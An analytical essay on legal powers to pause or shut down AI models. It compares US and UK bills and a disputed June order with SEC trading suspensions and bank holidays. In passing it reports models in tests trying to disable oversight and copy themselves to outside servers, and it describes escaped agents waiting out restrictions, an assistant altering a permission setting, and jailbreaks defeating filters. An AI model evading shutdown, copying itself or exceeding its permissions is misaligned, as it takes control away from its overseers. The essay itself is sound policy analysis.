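| Review | A petition within 48 hours, a court petition within 60 days and a report to Congress | A report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court for enforcement measures | The company can normally respond first; EU courts |

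In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it.

### The case for a shutdown law

Supporters have a strong argument for making companies build and maintain the switch, whoever is allowed to order its use. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says no law guarantees that companies can shut down a system that escapes human control. Anthropic cut off its users within hours in June, but its models were not resisting. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, says advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A company should find out whether its switch works before a model tries this outside a test. The British clause is better on this point because it requires exercises.

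Lieu also wants the government to have "clear authority and process". His bill would at least specify who decides, on what grounds, and how the company can object, all of which were in dispute in June.

Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network makes a commercial case for the switch, comparing it to the brakes that let cars go fast. Banks and hospitals may well prefer a model they know somebody can stop, though companies could offer them that without a law. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut models down. That is encouraging for the first half of the bill, but it is weaker evidence of whether voters want a cabinet secretary to decide when and for how long to use the switch.

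### The case against

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that such proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who may order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The American bill does name the person who decides, so the criticism applies better to its triggers. Investigators can count deaths and estimate damage, but it is much harder to establish that a model concealed an "intention". Loss of control could also cover some ordinary faults. If a programming assistant changed a permission setting to finish a task, it would arguably have altered a safety restriction without authorisation. The secretary could order only a proportionate response, but would judge both the incident and what response is proportionate.

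Another weakness is that the size thresholds are based on revenue and computing power. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls these poor measures of how dangerous a system is. A company that publishes a powerful model's weights but earns little from it would fall outside the bill.

The article's main objection is that a required kill switch would weaken security by giving attackers a target. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while still letting the government decrypt them. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in the chip. The article concedes that the Clipper Chip exposed private messages, whereas a kill switch would put the availability of a service at risk.

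I find this only partly convincing. Companies that run models on their own servers can already turn them off, and the American bill leaves the controls with them. Requiring companies to build remote switches into systems that customers run themselves would add more risk. The British clause seems riskier, because it would have required special equipment and government communication channels at data centres. But control over the building might be the only thing that works if a model has locked out its developer. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) mocks that scenario as science fiction.

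Harm to dependent services is a more serious concern, and it grows as banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI. A sudden shutdown could cause some of the damage it was meant to prevent. The American bill's option of moving customers to a backup or an earlier version is a sensible partial answer, but CISA only has to consider requiring it. Closing a whole data centre could be far worse, since it may also run services unrelated to the faulty model. Sobel himself reminded the Commons that the government says data centres "underpin almost all economic activity" (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

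The Cabinet Office's objection applies most strongly to countries that mainly use models developed elsewhere. Britain could protect a hospital from a faulty model by cutting the hospital's connection to it, but could not stop an attacker abroad from using the same model against that hospital. The US government has more control because several of the leading companies are American, but it could not order a foreign laboratory to stop or switch off an open-weight model that people were already running on their own computers.

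## What the financial rules suggest for pausing AI

American law limits an SEC trading suspension to ten business days, and the first circuit-breaker halt ends after 15 minutes. The AI shutdown powers proposed in Washington and London have no time limit, and neither does the European power already in force. Legislators could add a limit in one sentence, but a ten-day order would help only if officials could learn something useful in that time and the model could then return to service safely.

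### What could trigger a pause

A fall in the S&P 500 makes a good trigger for a trading halt because the number is public and needs no interpretation. There is no such number for dangerous abilities in AI models. In June, Anthropic and the government had the same report from Amazon but disagreed about whether it showed a serious flaw.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would instead base a pause on computing power, stopping any training run that needs more than a set number of calculations, such as 10²⁵. They prefer this to tests for dangerous abilities, which can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

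Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but a threshold based on it goes out of date as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a model that once took 10²⁵ calculations will take 1.25 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is one-eighth of the threshold. The stock exchanges had the opposite problem in the 1990s, when rising share prices made their fixed triggers too sensitive. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the threshold regularly, using tests of what models can do with a given amount of computing. Even an up-to-date threshold would not have helped in June, because Fable had already finished training.

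A formula for triggering restrictions looks more promising for groups of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for markets where these agents deal with one another. The triggers could include a sudden jump in transactions or one group of agents taking over a resource. The response would range from slowing particular agents to pausing all non-essential activity. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) also treats the automatic limits at trading firms as a model for layered oversight of AI.

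*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from Basel III, the international rules on how much capital banks must hold. Its requirements would tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax in calmer periods. By the paper's own account, its indicator cannot by itself distinguish a genuine acceleration from competitive racing. This limitation matters less for a gradual tightening than it would for a shutdown.

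When the dispute is about a single model, someone has to make a judgement, as the SEC's commissioners do. The law can still require that judgement to rest on facts that others can check. For example, *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of legal powers to halt AI systems, describes a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Under that law, a company must revoke a customer's license within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it no longer adds the label. An emergency law could require officials to find that a particular method made a model write a working cyberattack, and that independent testers had reproduced the result. A court could examine that finding much more easily than a finding of "unacceptable risk".

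### AI agents that trade

The Bank of England is studying the use of circuit breakers for AI that most resembles the original market safeguard. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that AI agents could worsen market swings if they react to the same events in the same way. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to simulate what makes agents herd. Breeden said this work could also explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

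This option is under study, and Breeden noted that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that a committee of MPs had earlier criticised the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI.

A switch that stopped the whole market would avoid most disputes about triggers, because exchanges could act on prices without judging anyone's AI model. The American circuit breaker would already halt trading if AI agents drove the S&P 500 down 7 percent. Stopping only the AI agents would be harder, because exchanges would need to know which orders came from them. If the agents usually did much of the buying, removing them could also deepen the fall.

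### What to stop

An order could block one of a model's abilities, close the model to the public or stop the training of a new one, and these options have quite different drawbacks.

| Target | Who bears the cost | How easily it resumes |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, through a filter or blocked accounts | People whose harmless requests the filter also blocks | Quickly, once the company changes the filter |
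| Public access to a model | Everyone who uses it or has built a service on it | Quickly, if the company keeps the weights, but users can't recover the lost time |
| A training run | The developer, whose computers stand idle, and later the people who would have used the model | From the last saved version, but the developer may not regain its lead |

A company can stop its own training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It is harder for a government to make sure that every company has stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) identified no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. But chips that report their own location or enforce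 limits on their use did not yet exist, even as working prototypes.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) recommends that officials look for the least disruptive step that would stop an incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking an account or internet address may be enough. An agent that has escaped without its operator noticing might require several broader measures at once. Existing law doesn't always offer this choice. *The Law of Stop* shows that several powers in the EU's AI Act apply to a system's availability on the market, and withdrawing a product from sale does not by itself switch off copies customers are already running.

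Cutting the electricity may not be the surest way to stop an AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough to stop an escaped system. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. The paper criticises current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. Delays in carrying it out would also weaken a time-limited pause, since a ten-day order achieves little if officials spend eight days finding the right computers.

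### The June order with a ten-day limit

Suppose Congress had given the Commerce Department a power like the SEC's, with a ten-day limit and the rule from *SEC v. Sloan* that the same facts cannot justify a second order. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, so the first full day was Saturday 13 June and the first full business day Monday 15 June.

| Limit | Days counted | Expiry | Compared with 30 June |
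|---|---|---|---|
| Ten calendar days | 13 to 22 June | Monday 22 June | Eight days earlier |
| Ten business days | 15 to 18 June, 22 to 26 June and 29 June (19 June was a federal holiday) | Monday 29 June | One day earlier |

If the law counted Friday 12 June as the first day, the order would have expired on 21 or 26 June.

The SEC's current limit would therefore have shortened the shutdown by only a day or so, but customers would have known from the start when it would end. A company like Legion LegalTech could have told its clients when to expect service again, or decided that switching to another model wasn't worth the trouble.

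The government would have had until 29 June to accept a fix, find another legal basis for the restriction or let the model return. One possible basis was a published rule covering all models with the same abilities, but the White House's final review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). If that review had started on 12 June, it alone could have lasted until 10 September. Agencies can ask for a faster review in an emergency and can skip public comment if they have good cause, so officials might have issued the rule in time, though they would still have had to explain their reasons publicly.

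A second order would have required new facts. The government's testers rejected Anthropic's first fixes, but that probably wouldn't count, because it showed only that the original danger remained. A separate way around the safeguards would be a better reason, as would evidence found after 12 June that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. If officials already had that evidence on 12 June, they should not have been able to save it for a second order. A law could prevent this by requiring the first order to list every ground known at the time, with a classified annex if necessary.

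The time limit would also have weakened the government's bargaining position. Anthropic wanted its models back and had no end date to wait for, which gave it a strong reason to improve the safeguards and promise earlier testing. With a ten-day limit, it could have done less and waited. Some people will see this as the limit's main fault, while others will think officials should not be able to obtain promises from a company by keeping its product off the market indefinitely. Allowing a longer restriction only after a fair hearing seems the best way to keep some pressure on the company.

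A ten-day limit would not make court review faster. Legion sued on 23 June, a day after a limit of ten calendar days would have passed. Courts would need to be able to rule on expired orders, as the Supreme Court did for Samuel Sloan. Otherwise, officials could avoid review by keeping every order short.

### When ten days would be too short

Ten business days was nearly enough in June because the main repair was a filter outside the model. If Anthropic had needed to retrain the model to fix the fault, the work could have taken months. Investigators might also need longer to reproduce a rare fault or to find copies of a model that had escaped.

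When ten days are not enough, the SEC can use its slower power under section 12(j), but the United States has no equivalent written for AI models. If Congress copied only the ten-day limit, officials might have to choose between releasing a model they believed was dangerous and finding a way around the limit. They might work around it, as the SEC did when it issued 37 consecutive orders against one company.

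Rasser's plan would allow more time. Amazon gave its warning on the evening of 11 June, so the 72-hour review would have ended on 14 June. If the 30 days for a written decision ran from then, the decision would have been due on 14 July. A fairer procedure could therefore have kept the models off two weeks longer than the real order did. But Rasser would also give officials milder options, and suggests that a narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring.

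Congress could combine the two approaches. Officials could order a pause on their own for ten business days, then extend it for up to 30 more if someone outside the department confirmed their finding in writing. A longer pause would require a hearing. The limits would have to cover every power officials might use on the same facts, including export controls. Otherwise the department could keep the pause going under different rules, as the stock exchanges did after recent SEC suspensions.

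### Who certifies a fix

The bank holiday of 1933 is a better comparison for an AI pause than a circuit breaker, because officials had to decide which banks were sound enough to reopen, whereas trading resumes after a circuit breaker without anyone certifying that the market is safe. The officials in 1933 could draw on years of bank examinations.

The nearest equivalent for AI is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. It has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from five companies before release. Rasser argues that a 72-hour review is feasible because testers would check one specific claim against what they already knew about the model, but he also reports that CAISI has only about 30 staff. CAISI judged the repairs, and its leaders can be replaced by the commerce secretary, who closed the models in June. Independent testers would make a closure or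 a reopening easier to trust, as long as the companies they judge don't choose or pay them.

The choice of test matters as much as who runs it. Anthropic's new filter almost always stopped Amazon's technique, but that is much weaker evidence that it would stop the next one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a trial of another system's safeguards. Testers spent 3,000 hours on it, and no single tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the system was then opened to a public challenge, several people did so within five days.

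Although no finite test can prove that a model is safe, a law could set the standard for restarting it in advance, such as a fixed number of hours of attacks by independent testers without a serious breach. The company would then know what it had to achieve, and officials could not keep raising the standard during talks. The model could also return in stages. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends restarting systems in a limited "safe mode" and keeping them there until tests show that the threat is gone.

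### Where the comparison fails

Gruetzemacher's paper uses the stock market halt as one model for handling accidents in which AI systems interact too quickly for people to control. Stopping the interaction may end the problem, so an automatic pause with a quick reset makes sense. This approach suits an AI system that deliberately resists control less well, because the system might leave copies of itself on other computers and wait for the restrictions to end. Gruetzemacher would keep each measure against such a system in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

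A financial panic often fades once people have time to think, but switching off a faulty AI model does not fix it, just as closing an insolvent bank does not make it solvent. The pause helps only if somebody uses it to repair the model, warn potential victims or fix the software that attackers could exploit. Fixing that software can help even if the model never changes, because defenders may need only a few weeks' head start.

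Copied weights are a bigger obstacle to a pause. Investors can sometimes trade a halted share elsewhere, but the main market usually still matters. A copied model does not depend on its developer in this way. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer, who thinks a local cutoff is technically trivial but a global one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". Vermeer thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

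Foreign developers can also continue while an American company waits. Breeden said openly available models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and Finke assumes that American developers lead Chinese ones by about seven months. The 17 days from 12 to 29 June are about 8 percent of a seven-month lead, while a six-month pause in training would use up most of it. But the June order stopped people from using two finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train the next one, so it probably did more to drive away customers than to slow the company's progress. Rasser worries that repeated shutdowns would push users towards cheaper Chinese models even if American ones remained better.

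Finally, a market-wide circuit breaker treats thousands of companies alike, whereas only a few companies make frontier models. An official who wants to punish one of them can easily write an order that affects nobody else. Publishing the test behind an order would help, because officials would have to restrict any other models that failed it or explain why they were treated differently. In June officials offered an explanation but did not publish the evidence for it. Applying the test to everyone could mean more shutdowns, though it would also give officials a reason to choose a narrow remedy.

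### Whether developers would rush to beat a pause

The magnet effect in markets might have a counterpart in AI, though this is only a conjecture for now. Developers who expect a pause might hurry to start training runs, release models or publish weights. They have some reason to expect one, since half of American adults in a poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier wanted a pause in AI development.

Developers are least likely to rush to act before a pause if the emergency order comes without warning. They also cannot speed up a long training run the way a trader can speed up a sale. Publishing weights is more worrying because it is quick and cannot be undone. A law that announced a pause months in advance would give developers the most opportunity to rush.

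Finke points out that if a limit has a known end date, developers who are confident it will expire could spend the time preparing to expand. The date would also give everyone with an interest in the outcome an obvious time to lobby governments.

Researchers could test whether expecting a pause causes a rush by comparing companies just above and just below the size thresholds in a proposed law. If it does, the larger companies should bring forward their training runs and releases by more, especially after news that makes the law more likely to pass. Competition also makes companies hurry, so faster releases alone would prove little. A cluster of training runs just below a computing threshold would show that developers were avoiding the rule, which is a related but different response. Early publication of model weights shortly before a law took effect would be stronger evidence of a rush. Researchers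 would need the dates on which companies planned and began their training runs, which companies may not want to share.

The few facts available don't suggest a rush. But OpenAI limited its June release at the government's request and paused training after a security breach, so neither step shows how a company would behave if it expected a legal pause.

### Pauses in development and how they would end

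Stopping the development of new models would usually take longer than repairing an old one, so the exit conditions matter more. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed pauses that begin when a model fails a test. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the procedure:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it.
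3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous ability and reduce the risk.
5. Work resumes when the model meets safety thresholds set in advance.

In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Schuett contrasted his scheme with an open letter from earlier that year that asked every laboratory to pause for six months. Under his scheme, developers would pause only if they had evidence of danger, and the length of the pause would not be arbitrary. He thought the main obstacle was a lack of reliable tests. That remains a serious objection, because a weak test would miss dangerous models and let developers resume too soon.

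American competition law is another obstacle. Stock exchanges coordinate their halts under rules the SEC has approved, but AI companies have no such arrangement. Felstead warns that a court might treat an agreement to pause as rivals agreeing to limit output, which is normally illegal whatever the reason. The notices, checks and penalties that would make the agreement effective would also help prove it existed. He thinks contracts with a shared outside auditor would be easier to defend, and that a law requiring the pause would largely solve the problem.

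In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn replied that the company had not answered those questions itself, including how well researchers would have to understand the inside of a model before development could resume. He argued that a pause without such conditions only defers the problem.

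Company policies can have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with a clear commitment to stop developing a model if it reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot reduce. Meta also set out four steps to follow during a pause. But its policy did not cover withdrawing a model after release, perhaps because the company had been publishing its models' weights.

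Finke compares several ways to end an international limit on training. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before the danger has passed. Progress in safety research would be a more accurate condition, but governments would find it harder to agree on whether they had met it. They could instead wait for a period without AI incidents, but somebody who wanted to prolong the limit might cause an incident.

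His solution is a five-year limit, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on those conditions within the five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. This resembles the bank holiday of 1933, when officials used the closure to finish planning the reopening. But an AI agreement would depend on rival governments, so Greece and Cyprus, where deadlines slipped, are a closer comparison.

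### Too weak or too dangerous

A short emergency power solves the wrong problem for people who fear that advanced AI could permanently escape human control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a halt that would last until there was justified confidence that further development would not cause a catastrophe. A short American pause could first give governments time to arrange a global one. Barnett and colleagues warn that unless governments start building the necessary tools now, they will find it difficult to halt development later, even if they want to. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development, according to Fortune (2026).

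On this view, the financial rules have the wrong default. When an SEC order expires, trading may resume even if the SEC is still worried. In Hall's article, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests the opposite default for AI, with chips that would stop working unless they received a regular signal from the authorities. If a mistake could be irreversible, it is reasonable to make people prove that continuing is safe. But whoever controlled the signal, or stole control of it, would have extraordinary power over the economy.

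Some people consider even temporary powers too dangerous. Two lawyers writing in the Washington Examiner argue that a required kill switch could itself cause a disaster. History also supports a related worry that emergency powers will outlast the emergency, since presidents kept using the authority behind the 1933 bank closure for more than 40 years. A time limit on each order would not have prevented this unless the power itself had also expired.

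Vermeer argues that companies have little incentive to shut down their own AI systems, even when they have a switch, because doing so is costly. A government power to order shutdowns could correct this, but officials may act too readily against a company they dislike, or hesitate when the economy depends on its model.

The two sides are partly discussing different powers. A ten-day order is a reasonable response to a disputed flaw in a model that one company runs on its own servers, because testers may be able to settle the facts in that time and the company can switch the model back on. The general risks of building more capable AI may take years to understand, so a ten-day order is a poor response to them. If governments want a long halt, they should pass a law or sign a treaty that explicitly provides for one and sets conditions for ending it, rather than string together short emergency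 orders, as the SEC mistakenly did.
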